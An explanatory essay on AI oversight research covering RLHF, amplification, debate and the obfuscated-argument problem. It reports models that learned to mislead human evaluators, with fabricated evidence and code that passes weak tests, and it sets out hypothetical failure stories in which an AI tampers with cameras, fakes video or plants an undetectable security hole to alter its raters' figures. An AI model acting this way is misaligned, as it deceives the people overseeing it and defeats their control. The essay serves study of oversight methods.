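# Theory-First and Empirics-First Approaches to AI Oversight, and How They Diverged

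## What is the oversight problem, and what counts as solving it?

AI oversight means judging what an AI system does and using those judgments to train, correct or restrain it. For chatbots and coding assistants, many of the judgments come from people who read outputs and rate them. This works as long as those people can tell good work from bad. But AI systems now do a good deal of work that their users and developers cannot fully check, and researchers have been looking for ways to supervise such work for about a decade.

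Since about 2018, research on AI oversight has followed two routes. Paul Christiano and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded, look for training methods with no plausible way to fail, and do much of the work on paper. Teams at the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build methods, measure how well they work on current models, and use the results to improve them.

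### Training from human judgments

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers everyday questions. It starts with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Someone asks the model to convert 350 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius, and it produces two answers, 177 and 210. A rater picks 177. The company collects many thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. In the usual version, if two answers score a and b, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer the answer scoring a with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The company then has the language model answer new questions, scores each answer with the reward model, and adjusts the language model so that high-scoring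 kinds of answer become more likely.

Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano led the research for an early paper on it, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), according to METR's short biography, *Paul Christiano*.

The procedure scores an answer by whether the rater approves it, and no step checks whether it is true. This is harmless for a temperature conversion, which anyone with a calculator can check, but less so for a 3,000-line payment program. The rater skims the code, reads the model's confident summary, runs two or three tests and approves. A faulty program that passes those tests earns the same score as a correct one. If such programs are easier to produce than correct ones, training will yield more of them.

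Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score it gets in training. Training raises the score directly, and developers hope that approval and correctness rise with it. They trained two small models, of about seven billion parameters each, and had people judge outputs from before and after training. On a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. On a programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

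The programming reward copied the evaluators' habits. In a pilot, they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in each problem's set. Correctness meant passing the whole set, 34 tests on average. Correctness barely rose on either task. Approval did rise, and evaluators made more mistakes:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
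|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of the same kind of task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

After training, the reading model selected evidence misleadingly or made it up. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but was still partly wrong. Wen and colleagues had not intended either behavior. They also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted misbehavior almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance here.

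The experiment used small models and evaluators who had little time. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading task, so the errors could be found with enough time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people check too briefly, but it doesn't test what happens when nobody is able to check. Expert raters may also have a bias that extra time does not fix. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent, since otherwise nobody would pay them to evaluate it, and that this assumption may bias their judgments. It adds that few people have studied this effect in scalable oversight research.

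Christiano's 2021 essay, *My research methodology*, offered a thought experiment for the case where no amount of checking helps. An AI sees the world through cameras. It predicts what the cameras would show after each possible plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan that should rate well. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, the best-rated plan may be one that quietly gathers resources and tampers with the cameras, because the raters see only the video and a faked video can look better than any real outcome. Christiano thought something like this was likely eventually, though it might take a long time. By September 2026 he was more worried. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that developers now train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and that recent incidents suggest the danger of agents undermining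 human control is more than theoretical.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition by Dario Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human oversight in training. It also cites a 2022 definition by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Paying for more rater hours can fix a shortage of human oversight, but it does not help when no person could follow the work in any number of hours.

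Recent papers mostly address the harder problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the task as supplying accurate training signals when the work is too complex for people to understand and verify directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows the overseer to be any evaluator weaker than the system, human or not. Researchers can therefore run experiments today, using a small model in place of the outmatched human.

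How much of this is in use depends on what one counts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that, as of October 2026, there was no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production. Companies may use them without disclosing it, however, and the claim relies on a fairly narrow meaning of the term. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* uses a broader one that includes Constitutional AI, in which a model gives feedback based on written principles. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that a written constitution is part of Anthropic's current work on its Claude models.

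### Two standards for a solution

Researchers also disagree about when a method is good enough. Christiano's worst-case standard is to reject a proposal if anyone can tell a plausible story in which it produces an uncompetitive AI or an egregiously misaligned one. In *My research methodology*, he called an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. Most work at the AI companies instead follows a standard that could be called empirical adequacy, under which a proposal is good enough if it measurably works on current models and their near successors.

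The two can differ greatly, as an imagined proposal shows. A company trains an AI to write software for its data centers. The raters cannot follow the code, so the company gives each of them a second AI that lists suspected faults in it. The raters study the list and score the code, and the company trains the coding AI on their scores.

To test for empirical adequacy, the company plants known faults in 1,000 programs. Working alone, the raters catch 55 percent of the faults. With the AI reviewer they catch 90 percent, and when the company repeats the test on its next, larger model, they catch 88 percent. (The company and these figures are hypothetical.) The proposal passes, so the company adopts it, keeps measuring, and expects to fix any problems that arise with later models.

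Under the worst-case standard, one plausible story of failure is enough to reject the approach. Suppose the coding AI becomes better at computer security than the reviewer and the raters. It writes a configuration file that opens a way into the company's systems, using a technique that neither the reviewer nor the raters would recognize even if they examined it. The AI can then use that opening to alter the performance figures the raters rely on. Code with the opening scores better, so training favors it. Nothing known about machine learning rules this out, and neither do the test results, because the people who planted the faults in those tests understood every one of them.

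The company could refuse any code that a person cannot follow line by line. That would prevent the failure in the story, but a rival without the rule would ship better software sooner. Uncompetitive methods also fail the worst-case standard, because developers under pressure would probably drop them.

The standard does not require a proof of safety. Christiano expected at best some convincing arguments, together with years in which people tried and failed to find a story of failure. He put the chance of finding a method that meets the standard at 25 to 50 percent, and admitted that the word "plausible" is imprecise. ARC describes a trade-off in which researchers can rule out most ideas on paper but may miss methods that work by exploiting the structure of realistic models. The imagined AI reviewer could be one such method, because models trained in the ordinary way may never develop a large,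 hidden lead in security over their reviewers. Under the worst-case standard, researchers cannot rely on that possibility until someone can establish it.

The case for empirical adequacy rests on models having improved gradually. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic: "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models." In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he argued from the behavior of trained models. He listed bad signs in early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as cheating on software tests and high rates of deception in evaluations, but still judged that the problem "increasingly looks solvable."

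The weak point of this standard is the phrase "near successors." In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a small model stood in for human supervisors and trained a stronger one. The best method closed 97 percent of the gap between the small model's performance and the best the stronger one could achieve. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. They tried only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the result does not rule out the approach, but it does show that a good result on one pair of models may not carry over to another.

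Evan Hubinger, an empirical researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Christiano does not dismiss methods that fail his own test. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports his view that better graders and fixes for reward cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Someone who needs a method for next year and someone who needs one for superintelligence can therefore reasonably judge the same evidence differently.

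### Who worked where

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He founded ARC in 2021. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. His job there was to design and run tests of frontier models, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. He returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026. His personal website also lists an advisory post at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

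After a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory, Leike joined DeepMind and built a prototype of RLHF there, according to MATS's *Jan Leike*. MDWiki's *Jan Leike* dates his move to OpenAI to 2021 and his appointment as co-leader of its Superalignment project, a program on controlling future superintelligence, to June 2023. He resigned in May 2024. Later that month he joined Anthropic to work on scalable oversight and related problems, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. Transformer described him in 2026 as leading Anthropic's Alignment Science team. By September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, was calling Hubinger the company's alignment science lead.

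Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute in December 2023 and officially started there in April 2024. He was a research director there and later chief scientist. In 2026 he left to start a nonprofit. Clark (2026) reported its launch under the name Sequent in the June newsletter *Import AI 461*. It is now called Resolution, and 80,000 Hours introduces Irving as its cofounder and chief scientist.

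"Theory-first" and "empirics-first" describe these researchers' emphasis, and most of them have done both kinds of work. METR, which measures what AI models can do, began inside ARC as ARC Evals. Christiano recommended pursuing theory and applied work in parallel, even in the essay that set out the worst-case standard. He gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experiments would matter. If theory did succeed, he expected applied work to take far more investment than the theory had. Irving, best known for the theory of debate, worked at an institute that ran experiments in which one team simulated a company's defenses against its own AI and another team attacked them. The researchers had to simulate the defenses because no developer had any in place when the experiments started.

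## What did iterated amplification and debate propose?

In 2018 a small group at OpenAI published two proposals for training AI systems on work that no person can judge alone. Both use AI to help with the judging. In iterated amplification, a person hands parts of a question to copies of the model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described debate in May, and Christiano, Amodei and Buck Shlegeris described experiments with iterated amplification in October. Iterated amplification was the older idea, and Irving's group thought of debate while trying to understand it.

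### One round of amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks "beyond human scale", such as planning a city's transit system. A person cannot reliably tell which of two plans is better, and finding out from experience would take about ten years.

In a round of iterated amplification, the person splits the question into parts: which plan serves riders better, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of the current model answers each part. The person weighs the answers and chooses a plan. The developers then train the model to go straight from the original question to the person's choice. In the next round, the person works with copies of this improved model, which can take on bigger parts.

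This procedure uses no outside measure of a good transit plan. Whether a plan is good depends on how the person trades cost against service, and Christiano and colleagues hoped the model would learn those values along with the skill.

A puzzle adapted from their experiments shows how the rounds build on each other. Eight numbered squares have arrows leading from one to the next: 1→3, 3→5, 5→2, 2→7, 7→4, 4→8, 8→6 and 6→1. The task is to find where a player lands after a given number of steps. The person can look up one arrow at a time, and the model starts untrained.

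In round one, the person is asked where a player starting on 1 lands after two steps. The model's answers are still random, so the person ignores them, looks up 1→3 and 3→5, and answers 5. After many such questions on different boards, the model can answer two-step questions directly.

In round two, the person has to work out where the player lands after four steps. The person asks one copy of the model where two steps from 1 lead and gets 5, then asks another copy where two steps from 5 lead and gets 7. The person answers 7 without looking up any arrows. Training then teaches the model to answer four-step questions directly.

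Each round doubles the number of steps the model can handle. With one extra lookup for odd numbers, five rounds cover every question up to 63 steps, the longest in the experiments. The real training ran continuously rather than in separate rounds. Mistakes also compound. If the model gets 99 percent of two-step questions right, its four-step training answers will be about 98 percent right. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, accuracy falls to about 85 percent by the fifth round.

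### What has to be true for it to work

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) stated two assumptions: that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify the smaller pieces that make it up, and that they can do the smallest pieces unaided. For example, someone defending a computer network could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and combinations of the two, then keep dividing the problem until the question is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

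The division does not have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, their joint answer is still worth imitating. Christiano and colleagues thought such an improvement was likely, since organizations often outperform the individuals in them. But in *Capability amplification*, Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) judged that making the combined system more capable was less tractable than the other problems he had laid out. In *My research methodology*, he went further and described knowledge that may not divide into parts at all.

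The other assumptions concern alignment, meaning whether the model still does what the person wants. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, requires both steps of each round to preserve alignment. If each copy behaves as the person would, the group of copies must do so too, and training a faster model to reproduce the group's answers must not give that model new aims. The post calls these conditions necessary but probably not sufficient.

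The training step is hard because a model can only imitate approximately. In the forum discussion *AI Safety via Debate*, Christiano gave the example of a robot that roughly copies the motions of picking up a glass, which may well fail to pick it up. He expected developers to add reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers the helped person approves of. That makes the method more practical but brings back the risk that the model learns to win approval with wrong answers. The helped person would have to judge answers well enough to prevent this.

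### Five puzzles

Christiano and colleagues tested the training procedure on five puzzles, with a short computer program in place of the person. The program knew how to split each question and combine the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program, so the researchers had to consult the program itself only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle:

| Puzzle | Question | How the program split it | Times consulted |
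|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item land after repeated shuffles? | Do half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Evaluate the variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
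| Union find | What label belongs to this group of linked points? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first stop on the way and measure from there | 24,000 |

They compared the result with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Amplification learned all five puzzles with at worst a modest slowdown, without ever seeing a correct answer to the full questions. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification also used about twice as much computation per question, because it had to generate its own training answers.

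The experiments showed that training can avoid collapse even when the model learns from a target that keeps changing because it depends on the model itself. They also suggest that teaching a model how to divide a problem can take far fewer examples than teaching it the answers, though Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples than these experiments used.

The puzzles could not show whether people can divide real problems, as Christiano and colleagues plainly stated. The program split every question correctly, and every question had a definite answer that the researchers could compute. The puzzles also did not test alignment, because a shortest-path problem involves no values that could be lost.

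The shortest-path program also shows that a way of dividing a task can work without being obviously safe. To find the first stop on a route, it took a suggestion from the model, sometimes tried a random neighboring point as well, and kept whichever looked closer. In the forum discussion, Christiano described a similar trial-and-error way to divide any task: get two solutions from the model, generate a third at random, and keep the best. He warned that this would be dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, because it selects for whatever scores well. A safe version of amplification needs people to find better ways to divide tasks, and the experiments did not show whether they can.

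### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game for two debaters and a judge. Both debaters see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge then decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. Developers can train a single model by having it play both sides, then use its opening answer without holding a debate.

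The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question whose answer might vary by setting.

They illustrated it by counting prime numbers. In a small version, the judge has time only to test whether one number is prime and do simple sums. The question is how many primes there are below 16. The correct answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, one of the debaters, claims seven.

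1. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. To reach seven, she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob, her opponent, disputes the second figure.
2. Alice divides that range again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. She claims one prime among 12 and 13 and one among 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair.
4. Alice has to name a number, and says that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

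The judge tested one number out of sixteen. Because each step halves the range, a range of 2^100 numbers would take only 100 steps. If Alice had said six at the start, Bob would have had no false figure to challenge. The debate is this short because it follows only the branch of the argument that Bob chooses to dispute. For the same reason, a debater who switches to a new argument partway through loses.

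### Why a limited judge can decide hard problems

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, q.

H alone can solve the yes-or-no problems in the class P. If a model may supply evidence x for H to check, the answer to a question q is yes when some x makes H accept, written ∃x H(q, x). This defines the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. Training on human approval resembles this case, since the person only has to recognize a good answer.

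If an opponent can reply with y, Alice wins only if she has a statement x that wins against every possible reply, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This follows because a standard theorem says that any PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

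PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner cannot tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score after two professionals play the game out.

The theorem assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues called it an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve every PSPACE problem. The theorem shows that a weak judge does not, in principle, have to limit what a model can learn, but it doesn't show that a trained model will play well enough for honesty to win. Later protocols, such as the one in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), limit the honest debater's computing power as well as the judge's.

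Irving and colleagues also found a gap in their argument. Debaters can check a long simulation by halving it, as Alice and Bob halved the range of numbers, but only if the simulation involves no chance. If every step includes some randomness, a dishonest debater can pick a series of events that are each plausible but together almost impossible, and an honest opponent then has no single false step to point to. The paper left this problem open, and a related difficulty, the obfuscated argument, later became a central objection to debate.

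They also worried about human judges, who tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Some conclusions rest on many weak pieces of evidence, and a debate that attacks one piece may be unfair to the whole conclusion. Training might also go in circles, with both debaters learning to be honest, forgetting how to expose lies, and then starting to lose to a liar.

### Handwritten digits

No language model in 2018 could hold a useful debate, so the experiment used pictures. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. The judge saw only four or six of the image's bright pixels.

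The researchers first trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, then ran the debates under two rules. Under the looser rule, the liar won if the judge named any wrong digit. Under the stricter rule, the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, no commitment | Honest side wins, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
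| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one digit made a large difference, because the honest debater could then choose pixels that ruled out that digit. Without this rule, and with only four pixels, an honest debater who moved first won 51.0 percent of the time. When the liar won despite the rule, it had usually claimed falsely that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because, under their rules, the honest debater could not reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have had ink.

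These results support the idea that a judge can learn more from opposing debaters than from a random sample of the evidence, but they are a weaker test of debate as a training method. The debaters were a search procedure rather than trained models, and the procedure tried 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge. The liar also couldn't show the judge a false pixel, and could mislead only by choosing which pixels to reveal.

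The team also played a game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal one true pixel. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's post about the paper, reports that the honest player tended to win, and that the team usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a fair chance. These were informal games among colleagues, and the team left a proper experiment for later.

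### Theory and experiment together

In theory, amplification and debate can solve the same problems, because polynomially deep recursion and polynomially long games are two ways of defining the complexity class PSPACE. They differ in who decides what to examine. In amplification, the person chooses the subquestions, and an error deep in the reasoning may never come up during training. In debate, the opponent gains by finding that error and steering the argument toward it. Christiano considered this the main advantage of debate.

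Neither 2018 paper treated theory and experiment as alternatives. "AI Safety via Debate" proved a theorem and tested a toy version of the game. It then called for mathematical models with fallible judges and limited debaters, as well as experiments with people, including on moral questions where the judge is biased.

Some of that work began at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described two people who knew quantum computing debating whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, in front of a judge who did not know the field. He explained that an honest debater can press a liar to name an algorithm, then narrow the dispute to algebra that the judge can check. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano, Irving and colleagues studied how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in fields the evaluators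 did not know (*Writeup*). Other experiments were slow to follow. In November 2022, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* still found many promising proposals of this kind but "relatively little empirical work to date."

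## Why did Christiano conclude that both could fail?

Amplification and debate both assume that people can check what a model knows if other models help them break it into small enough pieces. By 2021 Christiano had given two reasons to doubt this. A trained model may be unable to supply the pieces that justify what it learned, and even when it can, a dishonest debater may be able to hide one false step among thousands of true ones. The first reason came from the way of working he described in *My research methodology*, and the second came from debates between people.

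### The method of failure stories

Christiano applied the worst-case standard as a repeated procedure. He proposed a training algorithm and looked for a plausible story of how it could fail. If he found one, he tried to repair the algorithm or replace it with one that handled that story, then repeated the search.

If he could not break an algorithm, he specified it in more detail, because a precise proposal is easier to find fault with. If every algorithm seemed doomed, he added detail to the stories to see whether they contradicted themselves or known facts. Sometimes he then adopted an explicit assumption about the world and threw out the stories that violated it. If the stories held up and he had no new ideas, he tried to combine them into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would have counted as a second kind of success.

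One commenter compared this to counterexample-guided search, a technique from programming-language research. The goal is to find a training method x that is safe in every plausible world y, which has the form ∃x ∀y P(x, y). Researchers can't examine every world at once, but they can keep a list of the worlds where earlier methods failed, look for a method that is safe in all of them, and then look for a new world where that method fails.

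Christiano thought this stricter standard could be easier to work with. It often takes less time to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to work out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can also use extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work there too. An algorithm that works in many different cases has a good chance of working on future AI that nobody can yet describe. One reader objected that the speed was misleading, because a method has to survive every failure story, not just the first few. Christiano replied that researchers were still far from any method that was even hard to break, and that fast iteration would help until they had one.

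Christiano said his estimate of a 25 to 50 percent chance of success rested largely on "a soup of optimistic intuitions." In his experience, researchers can often either solve a theoretical problem or show clearly why they can't. Modern machine learning also relies on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, and he thought alignment might rely on similar algorithms.

### Knowledge that a model cannot justify

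Human feedback was the first method to fail this test, because the AI could tamper with its cameras. An obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed, as amplification and debate do. Christiano's story of how both methods could fail begins with knowledge that the assistants cannot explain.

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described a model that predicts what a person named Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may represent what Alice is thinking. Developers can check its predictions about her words but not about her thoughts. Christiano called information accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. He called all other information inaccessible.

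A model trained to answer questions about Alice's thoughts might learn to give the answer its trainers would find most believable. When the trainers cannot check, that answer scores at least as well as an honest one.

Amplification would break the question into parts instead. For example, training on a million documents might teach a company's model a language that none of the staff speak. The model translates a contract, and the staff want to check that a certain word means "lease" and not "sell".

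1. They ask copies of the model, which all answer "lease". This is no independent check, because the copies learned the word from the same training.
2. The real evidence is how writers used the word across the million documents. Reviewing it is a task that divides well: one assistant could summarize the first half, another the second, and so on down to single pages.
3. The copies cannot supply those summaries from memory. Training left them with a sense of what the word means, but the intermediate results behind everything they learned are too numerous to store in the model.
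4. The copies could read the documents again, but doing this for every question would mean repeating a large part of the training each time.

In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave a simpler example. Nobody can work out the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into smaller ones. Someone has to go and look, or read a page by someone who did. A model that has memorized the height may not be able to do either. Christiano said that the process of learning can be split into steps, but not into steps the finished model can perform.

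*My research methodology* gives a full failure story about a model trained on video. The model learns to predict events outside the camera's view, such as what code a computer is running, and these predictions are valuable. Developers who refuse to use them fall behind competitors who do. But if developers use them, the model may find a plan in which computers out of view end up faking the video, and its assistants have no way to reveal this.

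The objection depends heavily on speed, because copies that reread everything might give the right answer but too slowly to be useful. A reader of ARC's later report on eliciting latent knowledge made a similar point in *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate IDA* (2022), writing that the report's only counterexample to debate and amplification was that they seemed computationally uncompetitive with unaligned AI. The objection therefore matters less if developers are willing to accept a large slowdown.

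Christiano doubted that people could get by with accessible information alone. He compared people who tried to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. Such a company would let its code decay, use up its customers' goodwill and make no progress in research, because its tests measure none of these. He feared that people who relied on checkable facts would lose out in the same way to AI systems that used everything they had learned.

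### A manual that people can use

Christiano next proposed imitative generalization, which searches for something like a reference manual rather than for the numerical settings of a neural network, as ordinary training does. People use the manual to do the task themselves, and a model learns to imitate them.

Barnes (2021) illustrated the problem with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Every husky in the labeled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary network may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", a rule that works perfectly on the labeled photographs but fails when a husky is on grass.

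Under imitative generalization, developers look for the instructions z that maximize

log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

The first term measures how plausible people find the instructions on their own. The second adds up, over all the labeled photographs, how likely a person following the instructions would judge the correct label y to be for each photograph x. Models learn to predict both judgments, so people do not have to assess every candidate set of instructions.

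Suppose one manual describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another identifies huskies by white pixels. Both fit the labeled photographs equally well, so each scores −50 on the second term (all numbers here are invented). People find the first manual more plausible, so it scores −10 on the first term, while the other scores −25. The first manual wins with a total of −60 against −75. People then use it to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model trained on that sample labels the rest. Because people do the generalizing from snow to grass, the model only has to imitate them on the kind of photograph it will later see.

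Barnes called the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm." Searching through long texts for the best one is hard, and some skills are hard to put into words. Developers could instead give people a neural network with notes on what its parts detect, such as ears or fur. But the notes might be wrong. A snow detector labeled as a husky detector would do just as well as a real one on the original photographs, and people would have to notice that ears and fur had no effect on it to catch the error.

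In Christiano's stranger failure story for this proposal, the AI's best model of the world is a simulation of atoms, and the AI can read the video it has to predict directly off the simulation. A manual containing only the physics might score −100 for plausibility and −50 for fit, again using invented numbers. Adding a chapter that explains which groups of atoms are people might lower plausibility to −120, because the chapter makes more claims that might be false. The fit would stay at −50 because the physics already predicts every pixel, so the search would leave the chapter out. People could then use the manual to predict the video, but not to find out whether anyone is being harmed.

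Christiano found that this story was impossible as he had told it, because a computer cannot simulate every atom of a world that includes the computer itself. In a weaker version, the AI would have to use some higher-level concepts, but those could still be alien to people. He concluded that this could probably happen and went back to looking for a repair or a replacement.

One reader asked why people would be fooled, since they would surely notice that the manual left out what they cared about and could send the AI back for a better one. Christiano's interview with Filan suggests how they might miss the omission. An AI that represents the world as atoms can still predict what people will say on video, including about cats or happiness. When asked whether there is a cat in the room, it may report whether a person watching would say there is. If developers then ask it for a plan that makes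 people happy, they may get one that makes people look happy on camera. Christiano had been working mostly on this mismatch for three to six months, and it became central to ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge.

### Arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate has a further problem, which affects even knowledge that people can check step by step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which people debated physics problems before judges who knew less physics. The researchers changed the rules to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as using an ambiguous word and later choosing whichever meaning was more convenient. To stop that trick, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had not seen the later exchanges. (In the human experiments, a teammate could play the copy.) But they found no fix for the obfuscated argument, which contains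 a fatal error that neither debater can find.

They gave a recipe for building one in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows whether it is. She then asserts two things:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them must be false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true.

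Alice now defends each assertion in the same way. For the first, she picks a new statement, B, and asserts "if B, then A" and "if 'if B, then A' is true, then A is true." If A is false, exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on B. She does the same for the second assertion with another statement, C. She has now made four assertions, one of which is false, and it is equally likely to be any of the four. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and after twenty, more than a million.

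In the 2018 version of debate, Bob would win by steering the judge to the false assertion. Here he can only guess, and after ten rounds he has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right.

The judge cannot solve this by distrusting every long argument, because a dishonest Bob could claim that a sound argument contains an error he can't locate. Whether Alice or Bob is the dishonest one, the judge sees a long argument whose steps hold up whenever anyone checks them, and an opponent who insists that one of the unchecked steps is wrong. Alice's trick works if the judge sides with the person making the argument, but long honest arguments lose if the judge sides with the critic.

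Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify dishonest arguments. Sometimes one exists. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a huge number has no prime factors because it has none below some value X and none above it. An opponent who always knew which half to dispute could factor the number, and that may be far too hard. But the judge might learn to reject arguments of this form. The dishonest physics arguments looked more like honest ones, and the researchers could build them for every physics question they were studying. Honest arguments were also long. Two that were less than half written out already contained around 30 questions each. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps.

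They concluded that people should trust a debate only if its argument is short enough that checking random steps would find an error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. This undercut their own theoretical result that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. NEXP includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. They now thought that debate between realistically limited debaters could reach only MA. In MA, one party writes out a complete proof of manageable length and a checker that may use random choices verifies it, so there is much less need for a debate.

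Often no debater could write out the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when expressed in steps that a person can judge. Barnes and Christiano saw the same gap between human experts and laypeople. An expert can have good reason to be 90 percent confident in an answer but be unable to write an argument of reasonable length that would justify that confidence to a layperson.

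Amplification has a version of the problem too. A person may split a question into subquestions, some of which the model cannot answer. The resulting tree of questions can look just like a good one, and the only sure way to tell them apart may be to examine the whole tree.

These experiments showed that skilled people could construct such arguments, but did not measure how often trained models would do so or how often another expert would find the flaw. When a reader asked about showing the arguments to other experts, the researchers said they had not done so systematically. Others later designed prover-estimator debate to get around the problem.

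### When Christiano's view changed

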